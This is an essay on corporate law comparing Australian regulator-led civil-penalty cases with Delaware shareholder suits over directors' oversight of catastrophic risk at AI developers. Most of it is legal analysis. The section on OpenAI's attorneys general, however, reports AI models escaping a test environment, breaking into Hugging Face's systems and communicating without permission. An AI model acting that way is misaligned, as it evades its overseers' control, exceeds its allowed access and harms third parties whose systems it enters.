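# Directors' oversight of catastrophic risk: civil penalties sought by regulators compared with shareholder suits

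## Directors' duties and the two ways of enforcing them

A company's directors are responsible for how other people run it. This includes monitoring serious risks, even those that could kill or injure people with no connection to the company. In both the United States and Australia, directors have a legal duty of oversight, which requires them to see that information about serious risks reaches the board and to act on warnings. The two countries differ on who may take a director to court for neglecting this duty.

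In Australia a public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sues directors and asks a judge to fine them or ban them from managing companies. In Delaware, the state whose company law dominates American practice, shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Most of the leading US AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) are incorporated in Delaware, so directors who ignored warnings about a dangerous model would ordinarily risk a suit by shareholders rather than by a regulator. Australia is a useful comparison because its company law grew from the same common-law tradition as America's and gives companies much the same structure, but its methods of enforcement have become very different (Jones and Welsh, 2012, *Toward a Public Enforcement Model for Directors' Duty of Oversight*).

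### What a board does

Under Delaware's company statute, a company is managed by its board or under the board's direction. Modern companies are mostly managed the second way. Directors delegate the running of the business to officers such as the chief executive, and chiefly oversee those officers. According to Jones and Welsh, this oversight requires directors to understand the business, read its financial statements, attend meetings and ask questions before important decisions. If something seems wrong, they must look further, with outside lawyers or experts if necessary. They must also have a system for catching breaches of the law, and they must supervise the auditors. Oversight of business risk is a more recent addition that does not fall squarely within the traditional duties. It drew much more attention after the financial crisis of 2008.

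A non-executive director (usually "outside director" in American writing) has no management job in the company and learns about the business mainly from what management chooses to put in the board papers. The difference between executive and non-executive directors mattered a good deal in ASIC's case over Star Entertainment Group, an Australian casino operator that had dealt with a gambling promoter despite reports of its criminal links. ASIC sued seven non-executive directors and four senior executives, including the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, who also sat on the board. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), Justice Lee described Bekier as the main channel of information between management and the board, with a responsibility to take all reasonable steps to tell the board about legal, financial and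 reputational risks.

Directors who receive information through that channel have a less demanding duty. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, a law firm's commentary on the earlier judgment about liability, non-executive directors may rely on what management tells them without checking it, until they learn something that would make a careful director suspicious. In March 2026 the court found Bekier and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, in breach of their duties and dismissed the claims against all seven non-executives, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The judge wrote of his "disquiet" at how little the seven had pressed management. But a board that is told little seems to have little to act on, and this problem is likely to be worse when only the company's own engineers understand a technical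 risk.

### Care, loyalty and oversight

The duty of care concerns directors' attention and competence, and the duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve. A director is careless if he approves a new product without reading the safety report, and disloyal if he steers a contract to a firm he secretly owns. Oversight failures are harder to classify because they usually involve inaction, such as when the board never arranged to hear about safety, or heard and did not follow up.

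Australian law treats such a failure as a lack of care. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with reasonable care and diligence, and Jones and Welsh identify it as the nearest Australian equivalent of the American oversight duty. *Directors Duties*, a guide for the Australian Parliament by Pyburne and Murphy, also sets out separate provisions that require good faith and forbid directors to misuse their position or the information it gives them.

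Delaware law lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages for careless acts. Such clauses are very common, but they cannot excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder who wants damages from directors over an oversight failure therefore has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors consciously disregarded a duty they knew they had. A board that was merely inattentive may have broken the law in Australia but owe nothing in Delaware. Both systems also have a business judgment rule, which protects informed, honest and disinterested business decisions from court review, though Jones and Welsh found that Australian directors had rarely invoked it and had failed when they did.

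### Whose harm counts

Directors owe these duties to the company, not to customers, neighbours or the public, and this limits what oversight law can do about catastrophes. If a company's product kills several hundred people, their families may well have claims against the company, but they cannot recover for the deaths by suing its directors for poor oversight. In a case against the board, the deaths count through the losses they cause the company, such as compensation, fines, lost customers or a lost licence.

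Arlen (2023), in *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, explains the problem in terms of externalities, which are harms that a company inflicts on others and does not have to pay for. A board pursuing profit is inclined to ignore them. Delaware law partly addresses this by barring directors from knowingly causing the company to break the law, even when doing so is profitable. Directors who do so can be personally liable for the company's resulting losses. However, the rule applies only where there is a law to break, and there may be none where a technology is new. Directors' liability is also limited because a company can lose no more than it has. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, further deaths do not increase the loss that its directors might have to cover.

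Australian courts have interpreted the company's interests more broadly. Kingsford-Smith (2021), in *Australian Directors' Duties*, draws on the 2016 *Cassimatis* decision, which concerned a financial advice firm whose directors were also its only shareholders. The directors argued that the company had no interests apart from theirs, but Justice Edelman held that a company has a real interest in its reputation and in acting lawfully, whether or not anyone would catch it breaking the law. The firm had put its licence at risk by giving unsuitable advice to vulnerable investors, a prospect the judge called "catastrophic", meaning catastrophic for the firm. Customers stood to gain from the ruling, but Kingsford-Smith accepts that the interests in danger were still the company's own. Her larger argument is that section 180 has become partly a private duty to the company and partly a public standard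 of conduct, though she acknowledges that it remains controversial to say that directors owe this duty to the world at large.

When ASIC sues, it does not have to prove that the company lost anything, only that the directors exposed it to an unreasonable risk of loss. Justice Edelman compared this to driving at 200 kilometres an hour on a public road and happening to hit nobody. A shareholder who sues for damages needs a loss to recover. This difference matters a great deal for rare disasters, because a regulator could in principle bring a case over a near miss, whereas a damages suit will tend to come after the disaster, or at least after an expensive scandal.

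### What makes a risk catastrophic

A catastrophic risk, in ordinary terms, is a risk of mass death or very large damage from one event. California's SB 53, a law on AI developers enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that costs over $1 billion in lost or damaged property (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a developer's work on a "frontier model" (one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train) must contribute materially to the harm.

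The statute also restricts the kind of incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

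Risks from information that a model provides do not count if the information was already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than another such model. Risks from lawful activity of the federal government do not count either, nor does harm from a model working with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" might suggest. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, and the crash of one full airliner would easily meet it by size alone. But the words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as thousands of unconnected frauds, however large the total. SB 53 places its obligations on the developer as a company. It provides a measure of the danger a board should watch for, but the board's duty to watch for that danger comes from company law.

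### Two routes to court

When directors damage their company, the right to sue them belongs to the company, but the directors ordinarily decide whether it sues. A derivative suit avoids this problem by letting a shareholder sue in the company's name. Any damages go to the company, so the shareholder gains only through the value of their shares, which for most investors is hardly enough to justify a lawsuit. The lawyers have a stronger incentive because their fees come out of whatever the suit recovers.

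The suit against Boeing's directors over the safety of the 737 Max shows how strong that incentive can be. Hill and Shapira (2026), in *Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture*, report that the shareholders' lawyers went through more than 44,000 internal documents and received almost $40 million of a $240 million settlement. Hill and Shapira regard the search for damning information about what individual directors knew, and when, as the great strength of private litigation. They also concede that the interests of shareholders and their lawyers do not always match those of society, since shareholders sometimes profit from a company's bad behaviour. Lawyers may also turn down a case that promises little money, even if the danger to the public is great.

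Shareholders' oversight suits in Delaware are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about Caremark International, a health-care company. Chancellor William Allen had only to decide whether to approve a settlement, and he thought the directors had probably done nothing wrong. But he wrote in his opinion that a board must make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to it. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and made bad faith an essential part of the claim. Jones and Welsh concluded in 2012 that shareholder suits no longer disciplined directors. Hill and Shapira, drawing on another fourteen years of cases, find that Delaware's courts have since become more willing to examine what boards did, although the standard remains high.

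In a civil-penalty case, the regulator, ASIC, sues in the public interest under the rules of evidence and procedure for civil cases. If it proves a breach, the court formally declares it. The court may order the director to pay a civil penalty, a sum paid to the state without any criminal conviction. Kingsford-Smith notes that only ASIC may ask for this penalty. The court may also impose disqualification, a ban on managing companies for a set period, and order compensation for the company. In the Star case, the court ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him for six years, and ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Both filed appeals in July 2026. Justice Lee said that the main purpose of such orders is to deter, and that the court was not exacting retribution.

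Australia tried criminal enforcement before it adopted civil penalties. Victoria made breach of directors' statutory duties an offence in 1958, and other states followed. By 1989 a federal Senate committee had found that public enforcement was lacking, and critics complained that so few prosecutions ended in prison that the law was falling into disrepute. Parliament added civil penalties in 1993. According to Jones and Welsh, the argument was that they would be easier to obtain than convictions and would therefore deter more. In 1999 Parliament removed criminal liability for breach of the duty of care.

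### Other cases that may follow the same disaster

Worse conduct can be prosecuted as a crime. An Australian director who dishonestly breaches the duty of good faith, either intentionally or recklessly, faces up to 15 years in prison. The public prosecutor, not ASIC, brings that case. A director can face both criminal and civil-penalty proceedings. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Dawson (No 3)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia held that a man's earlier guilty plea and completed prison sentence did not prevent a civil-penalty case against him, and banned him from managing companies for life, as Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court bans director for life despite earlier proceeds-of-crime conviction* reports.

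Regulators can also fine the company itself. Under SB 53, the developer pays up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Shareholders ultimately bear the loss from such a fine, while the directors who let the violation happen may lose nothing. Hill and Shapira observe that large companies often write off such sums as a small cost of doing business, which is a good part of the case for pursuing individuals.

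Investors may also sue for their own losses. They typically claim that they paid too much for their shares because the company misled the market about its troubles. Any money recovered goes to those investors, whereas in a derivative suit it goes to the company.

Australia and the United States each rely heavily on one route for oversight failures, though each also has some form of the other. Australian shareholders can bring derivative suits, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can already act against some conduct that is in substance a breach of directors' duties. The two routes differ as follows.

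| | Derivative suit (Delaware) | Civil-penalty case (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | A shareholder, in the company's name | ASIC, in the public interest |
| Fault required | Bad faith | Lack of reasonable care and diligence |
| Sanction | Damages, or a settlement in their place | Civil penalty, disqualification, and compensation if the company suffered a loss |
| Who receives the money | The company, less the lawyers' fees | The Commonwealth (penalties); the company (compensation) |

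## Who can bring a case against an AI developer's board

A company's place of incorporation largely determines who may sue its directors. American courts apply the company law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders, wherever the company has its offices and customers. A developer run from San Francisco may therefore be subject to Delaware's rules, and it can change which rules apply by reincorporating elsewhere.

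### Who controls the main developers

In early December 2026 the five main American developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Home state | Listed? | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware (public benefit corporation) | No | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director |
| Anthropic | Delaware (public benefit corporation) | Yes, since November 2026 | Seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters; a trust elects most of the board |
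| Alphabet (Google) | Delaware | Yes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a narrow majority, through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Delaware | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Texas | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk had about 85% before the share sale |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public at $83 a share and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the sale raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI does not plan to list until 2027. xAI, which develops the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, whose board is therefore responsible for those models. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

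Ordinary investors cannot vote out the board of any of these companies. The right to sue is therefore more valuable to them than it would be in a company with dispersed votes, where unhappy shareholders could elect other directors.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangements. Through a company called Founder LLC, the co-founders hold a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's reading of the successive drafts of the prospectus, found no founders' share in the first draft. The share has no expiry date, but if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the share without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic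 AI Incident*. Google and Amazon each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that they receive shares without ordinary voting rights.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds another special share and elects most of the seven directors. It elects three outright, the founders' votes decide three more, and the trust nominates the seventh. Its majority therefore depends on the seventh seat. Boston 25 News reports that this director cannot take or lose the seat without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Nasdaq's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" and has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela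 Amodei, on it, according to The Standard. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together.

### Suing as a shareholder in Delaware

The owner of a single share can bring a Caremark claim, because it is an ordinary derivative suit and Delaware law sets no minimum holding for those. However, section 327 of Delaware's company statute requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the events in dispute, and the courts also expect the plaintiff to keep them until the case ends. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading could not ordinarily sue over a warning that the board had ignored the previous summer, but an employee or venture fund that held stock at the time could.

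The demand rule is a more serious obstacle. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must either ask the board to bring it or persuade the court that asking would be futile. Delaware's Supreme Court restated the test for futility in 2021, in a case about Facebook, now Meta. For each director, judges ask whether that person gained personally from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained from it or faces such liability. If at least half the directors each meet at least one of these conditions, the shareholder can proceed without asking the board.

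On a full Anthropic board, the plaintiff would have to disqualify four of the seven directors. In a case about the founders' decisions, the obvious first two would be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei. The founders' votes also decide who fills a third seat. Even if the plaintiff disqualified all three, they would still have to disqualify at least one director whom the trust had elected or nominated. Delaware courts do not treat directors as dependent on whoever elected them because of the election alone. A trust-elected majority meant to protect Anthropic's mission could therefore make it harder for a shareholder to take control of the company's claim from the board. The plaintiff's best argument in an oversight case is usually that the directors themselves are likely to be liable, but showing this requires detailed evidence of bad faith at the start of the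 case.

Shareholders can sue even when one person controls the votes. Mint's *Meta suspends plan to issue new shares to Mark Zuckerberg* reports that investors including the California State Teachers' Retirement System are challenging Meta's plan for new non-voting shares, which would let Zuckerberg sell stock without losing control. He could win any shareholder vote on the plan, but CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that Meta has agreed not to issue the shares until after a trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery, due to begin in April 2027. The dispute is about money and control rather than safety, and large investors have an obvious financial reason to sue.

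### The separate suit over public benefit

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their shareholders a further ground for suing. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

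Under Section 367, plaintiffs can enforce this duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

Section 367 counts outstanding shares. Anthropic's were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so 2% would be $22 billion. The commonly quoted $1.5 trillion valuation, which would put 2% at $30 billion, includes shares the company has yet to issue. Because Anthropic is now listed, a group of investors with $2 million of stock between them, or about 24,100 shares at $83, could sue instead. Going public reduced the shareholding needed for this kind of suit by a factor of roughly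 11,000.

OpenAI is unlisted, so the full 2% threshold applies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, values the Foundation's 26% stake at close to $200 billion, which implies that the company is worth roughly $770 billion and a 2% holding $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft, which held 27% in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026), could each qualify alone, and smaller investors may pool their shares. But investors with enough shares to qualify stand to gain a great deal from OpenAI's growth, and they seem unlikely to complain that it is growing too recklessly. If OpenAI lists in 2027, its shareholders will also be able to use the $2 million alternative.

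Anthropic's trust holds one share, far below the 2% needed to sue to enforce the duty to balance. The share presumably has no market value either, because it has no economic rights and the trust cannot sell it. Although the trust is responsible for protecting the mission, it could not sue on the basis of that share and would have to rely on its power over board seats.

Directors have substantial protection even against shareholders who do qualify. Section 365 treats a balancing decision as proper if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless a director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise, failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause. Such a clause can therefore shield directors from damages even if a court decides that they balanced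 badly. An order to change a decision is a more realistic aim for a balancing suit.

People outside the company cannot use this law. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Somebody injured by a Claude model would need another legal claim. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already trying another claim by suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm, but the companies are the defendants in that case.

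The 2% and $2 million thresholds apply only to suits that enforce the duty to balance. A shareholder with one share can still bring a Caremark claim against the board of a public benefit corporation, for instance because the directors ignored safety reports and the company suffered a loss. But the two kinds of case may be difficult to separate. A complaint that the board put revenue before safety sounds a lot like a complaint about balance, and defendants have good reason to describe it that way. The current wording of section 367 supports that argument better than the earlier wording did. The Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) provision covered only derivative suits, whereas the present text covers any action to enforce the balancing requirement. Shareholders would do better to allege that the board never received or considered the information, because then there is no balancing decision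 to protect.

Courts have had few chances to settle such questions. Public benefit corporations have existed in Delaware only since 2013, and CNA reports that courts have interpreted the law in very few cases. In one such case earlier in 2026, a judge held that the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the highest reasonable price when they sell the company.

### OpenAI's mission-only clause

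The charter of OpenAI Group, OpenAI's commercial company, departs from directors' ordinary duty to balance competing interests. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained this clause when they reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

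OpenAI's charter makes it very hard for shareholders to win a suit over revenue lost when the company withholds a model for safety or security reasons. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over security concerns. An investor might object that the decision cost the company a lot of revenue, but the charter forbids the directors to give that revenue any weight. Anthropic's directors have no such instruction and must balance shareholders' interests against other interests even when a model is dangerous, although Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the board may not resolve a conflict in their favour.

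The clause could help a shareholder with the opposite complaint, that the board approved a dangerous release because a competitor was taking its customers. Directors who knew about the clause and weighed the lost sales anyway would appear to have consciously disregarded a known duty, which is bad faith. The shareholder could also argue that the clause replaces balancing, so neither the 2% threshold nor the special protection for balancing decisions applies. This argument is untested but follows fairly naturally from the text.

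A well-advised board could argue that staying ahead of less careful competitors served the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that the directors were privately motivated by money. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" issue, so the scope of the clause is also unclear. A shareholder seeking damages would still need to show that the company had suffered a loss.

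The Foundation is better placed than any other shareholder to enforce the clause. It can replace the directors of OpenAI Group at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and has more than enough stock to sue. But nearly all of its own directors also sit on the commercial board, so if it sued over a safety failure, most of them would be voting to sue themselves. The only directors not on both boards are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

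### SpaceX and the Texas threshold

Shareholders of SpaceX have much less access to the courts. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 29, lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the outstanding shares before bringing a derivative suit (Truth on the Market, *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, 2026). SpaceX adopted the full 3%, a stake worth roughly $53 billion at the company's offer-price valuation of about $1.77 trillion. According to Fortune (2026), which used a somewhat lower valuation, only Musk was likely to own enough stock to sue.

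This threshold has a much wider effect than Delaware's 2%. It applies to derivative suits in general, including one alleging that the board ignored warnings about an xAI model, and unlike Delaware's, it has no $2 million alternative for listed companies. An investor with $10 billion of SpaceX shares could not bring a claim that the owner of a single Alphabet share could bring in Delaware.

A plaintiff who did own 3% would then have to follow SpaceX's rules about where to sue. According to the law firm Lowndes' summary, *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder Disputes*, disputes about directors' duties go first to the Texas Business Court, a specialist state court. If a court decides that a dispute does not belong there, it goes to private arbitration. If arbitration is also unavailable, the bylaws require the case to go to the federal court in Houston or, failing that, the state courts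 of Harris County (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Shareholders give up their right to a jury and to class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of many for the investors' own losses, but they can still bring derivative suits.

Compulsory arbitration became possible only after the US Securities and Exchange Commission reversed its long-standing opposition in September 2025 (Sen, Kerber and McGee). Arbitration is private, so even a successful case might tell the public little about what a board knew. Anthropic could not copy the arbitration term for oversight claims while it remains a Delaware company, because Section 115 of the state's company statute forbids any charter or bylaw from keeping claims about directors' duties out of Delaware's courts. The same rule binds Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, but any of them could escape it by reincorporating in Texas if those who control the votes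 agreed.

### When ASIC can sue the directors of a foreign company

Australia's Corporations Act gives the corporate regulator, ASIC, the right to sue over a breach of section 180. ASIC does not have to own shares or make a demand on the board before suing. The company may also sue, but only for compensation. A member of the public can only complain to ASIC, which decides whether to take up the case.

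Section 180 can reach an American board. It applies to the directors and officers of a "corporation", and the Act's definition of that word includes companies formed abroad. Section 186 then limits the duty's territorial reach. For a foreign company, the director's act or omission must have occurred in connection with at least one of the following:

- the company carrying on business in Australia;
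- something the company does, or proposes to do, in Australia;
- a decision by the company whether or not to do something in Australia.

The director need not live in Australia or have been there when the breach occurred. If a board in San Francisco ignored a serious warning and approved a model for release to Australian customers, the approval would be a decision to do something in Australia, and ASIC would have a good argument that section 180 applied. A developer with an office in Sydney would find it hard to deny that it carried on business in Australia, because having a place of business there is enough under the Act.

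Other failures are harder to connect with the company's Australian business. A model might escape during testing in an American data centre, months before release, and do all its damage in the United States. Even if the company sold other products in Australia, the board's mistake would not obviously be connected with that business. The hardest case is probably a board that never set up any system for reporting safety problems, because that omission affects everything the company does, including in Australia. ASIC could argue that the Australian business was therefore run without proper oversight. The directors could reply that section 186 would hardly restrict anything if a general failure at head office were enough.

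Many foreign companies operate through an Australian subsidiary. Section 180 applies to the subsidiary's directors without the territorial test, since the subsidiary is an Australian company. But a local sales director is unlikely to have decided whether the parent's model was safe, and suing that person would do little to improve oversight at the parent company in San Francisco. To pursue the people who made the decision, ASIC would have to rely on section 186, and most of the witnesses and documents would be in another country. It might then struggle to collect a penalty, because American courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties.

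### What the attorneys general can enforce against OpenAI

For OpenAI, the closest equivalents to ASIC are the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whose role comes from charity law. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of such nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the nonprofit is incorporated elsewhere. Neither official needs to own stock or prove that shareholders lost money.

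Both used these powers during OpenAI's restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the nonprofit keeps the Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit and lets the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the commercial company's control or mission, or to the loss of its own power to appoint that company's directors. Senior people from the commercial company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, and OpenAI cannot end it without the attorney general's written consent.

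The agreement also records that the nonprofit's directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. An attorney general could therefore sue them for failing to use the nonprofit's powers, for example if they let a release go ahead after the committee learned that the model was dangerous. Because the two boards overlap so much, such a case would involve most of the commercial company's directors. It would concern their conduct as trustees of a charity, however, not the duties they owe to OpenAI Group's shareholders.

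An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 shows where these powers might matter. The company's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and that staff had noticed agents communicating without permission as early as May. Kolter had testified in separate litigation that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The attorneys general can ask the nonprofit directly. California's may also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major changes such as a sale of control, though not ordinary safety decisions.

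This supervision depends on OpenAI's unusual history as a charity. Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no nonprofit parent, so the attorneys general have no equivalent way to supervise their boards.

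## Getting the evidence of what the board knew

An oversight case depends on what management told the directors and what the directors did next. Most of the evidence is inside the company. Delaware shareholders face more difficulty at the start, because a judge will dismiss their complaint unless it already contains detailed facts about the board. ASIC can compel documents and sworn answers before it sues, but it faces difficulty at trial, where the directors do not have to testify or help it prove its case.

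### From demand to complaint in Delaware

Section 220 of Delaware's company statute lets shareholders inspect certain company records by making a books-and-records demand. Shareholders usually do this before filing an oversight suit, because discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence between opponents) normally begins only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Cleary Gottlieb's *Caremark Claims on the Rise Fueled by Section 220 Demands* looked at four oversight claims that survived in the year and a half after Delaware's Supreme Court revived the doctrine in 2019. In three of them, the shareholders had inspected company records first.

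The shareholder writes to the company under oath, stating a purpose and describing the records wanted. Investigating possible misconduct by directors is an acceptable purpose. Under the Delaware Code, a shareholder who is refused, or gets no reply within five business days, can ask the Court of Chancery to order inspection. A shareholder who sues before the five days are up, or fails to verify the final version of the demand, may lose the right to inspect anything, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements*.

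The shareholder must also show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing. This is the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law and requires only some evidence that wrongdoing is possible. In a March 2026 case about the media company Paramount, the state's Supreme Court held that sufficiently reliable hearsay can count and that evidence emerging after the demand can count in exceptional circumstances (A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). Skadden's *Hindsight Is 2020* (2026) describes another Paramount case, in which a magistrate ordered the company to produce informal board materials because a New York Times article contradicted the minutes. A shareholder making a demand today would have to meet a stricter standard to get such materials.

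Shareholders can also use evidence from public investigations. Vice Chancellor Montgomery-Reeves considered a shareholder demand to the health insurer UnitedHealth that drew on a whistleblower's lawsuit over Medicare billing. The federal government had spent five years gathering the evidence in that lawsuit, including more than 600,000 documents and testimony from 20 employees.

The suit over Boeing's 737 Max shows how much a demand could once produce. The shareholders' complaint, available through Docket Alarm, cites internal documents that they obtained after a demand and then a trial over access. In *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) put the total at over 44,100 documents and 630,000 pages. The lead plaintiffs, public pension funds from New York and Colorado, used them alongside press reports and congressional testimony to describe the board's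 work in detail. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and no committee's charter mentioned it. They also cited talking points for a board call after the first crash, which the chief executive and other executives had circulated among themselves. The talking points cast doubt on press accounts of the software's role. Zurn let the oversight claim against the directors proceed.

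### Missing minutes and blacked-out pages

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if Boeing produced no record of something helpful to the directors, no such record existed. The company holds the records and has a strong incentive to produce those that show a careful board. If 630,000 pages contain no board discussion of whether a new aircraft is safe, the board probably didn't discuss it.

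Delaware judges have treated heavy redaction similarly, according to Hill and Shapira. Companies facing oversight claims often black out discussions of compliance, citing the confidentiality of legal advice, while their directors maintain that they did their job. A judge may then infer that the hidden passages do not show the board responding to the problem. Otherwise a company could conceal its records and still take credit for what they might contain. Directors could rebut the inference at trial, but most companies settle before then.

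Records that show board oversight can also defeat a suit. A door plug blew off a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, and shareholders again inspected the company's records before suing. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) found that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years, and she dismissed the case. The defendants could rely on the full documents because the shareholders had cited many of them in the complaint. A company may now require the shareholder to agree in advance that any later complaint incorporates everything the company produces.

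Investors suing Boeing over the door-plug incident in a federal court in Virginia had received millions of pages through discovery. The Delaware shareholders asked for copies, but Zurn refused. *Chancery Court Bars Discovery to Support Demand Futility*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that shareholders at this stage can use only what they obtain through a books-and-records demand, unless circumstances are unusual.

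### What Delaware removed in 2025

The Delaware Court of Chancery has explained that, before 2025, a company that kept proper minutes could usually satisfy a demand by producing its formal board records. Morris James' *Scarantino v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2026) describes the production of emails and other informal materials in that period as "the exception and not the rule". But Hill and Shapira cite a 2019 order requiring Facebook to produce private emails of its senior officers and directors.

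In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced this case-by-case approach with a fixed list. For an oversight claim, the important items are:

- minutes of board and committee meetings, and records of any action they took;
- materials that the board or a committee received in connection with actions it took;
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The list also covers the charter, the bylaws and some recent financial statements and shareholder communications. It leaves out informal email, which shareholders had often fought to obtain (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). Companies may also redact anything not specifically related to the shareholder's purpose. The changes apply to demands made after 17 February 2025, the day the bill was introduced (Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220*, 2025).

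A shareholder can get records outside the list in two ways. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce their functional equivalent, such as emails recording what the board decided. For anything else, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that specific records are "necessary and essential", which is difficult when the shareholder has never seen them.

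In an early ruling under the new law, in December 2025, a magistrate gave a shareholder of a company called Unation nearly everything he asked for, including records outside the list. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) explains that the company never appeared in court, so nobody contested his claims. He was also its former chief executive and largest shareholder, and presumably knew better than most shareholders what to ask for. The ruling may therefore make the law look more generous than it is.

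A contested case in August 2026 went differently. Shareholders of Dayforce, a payroll software company, were investigating its $12.3 billion sale to a private equity firm. Dayforce had told them that no executive discussed a future job with the buyer before signing. The day after the announcement, its chief executive posted that "This will continue to be fun!!" In *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc*, Magistrate Mitchell (2026) found a credible basis for suspicion but refused access to informal messages about the chief executive's job, because the shareholders had not shown that the messages were the only meaningful source of the information.

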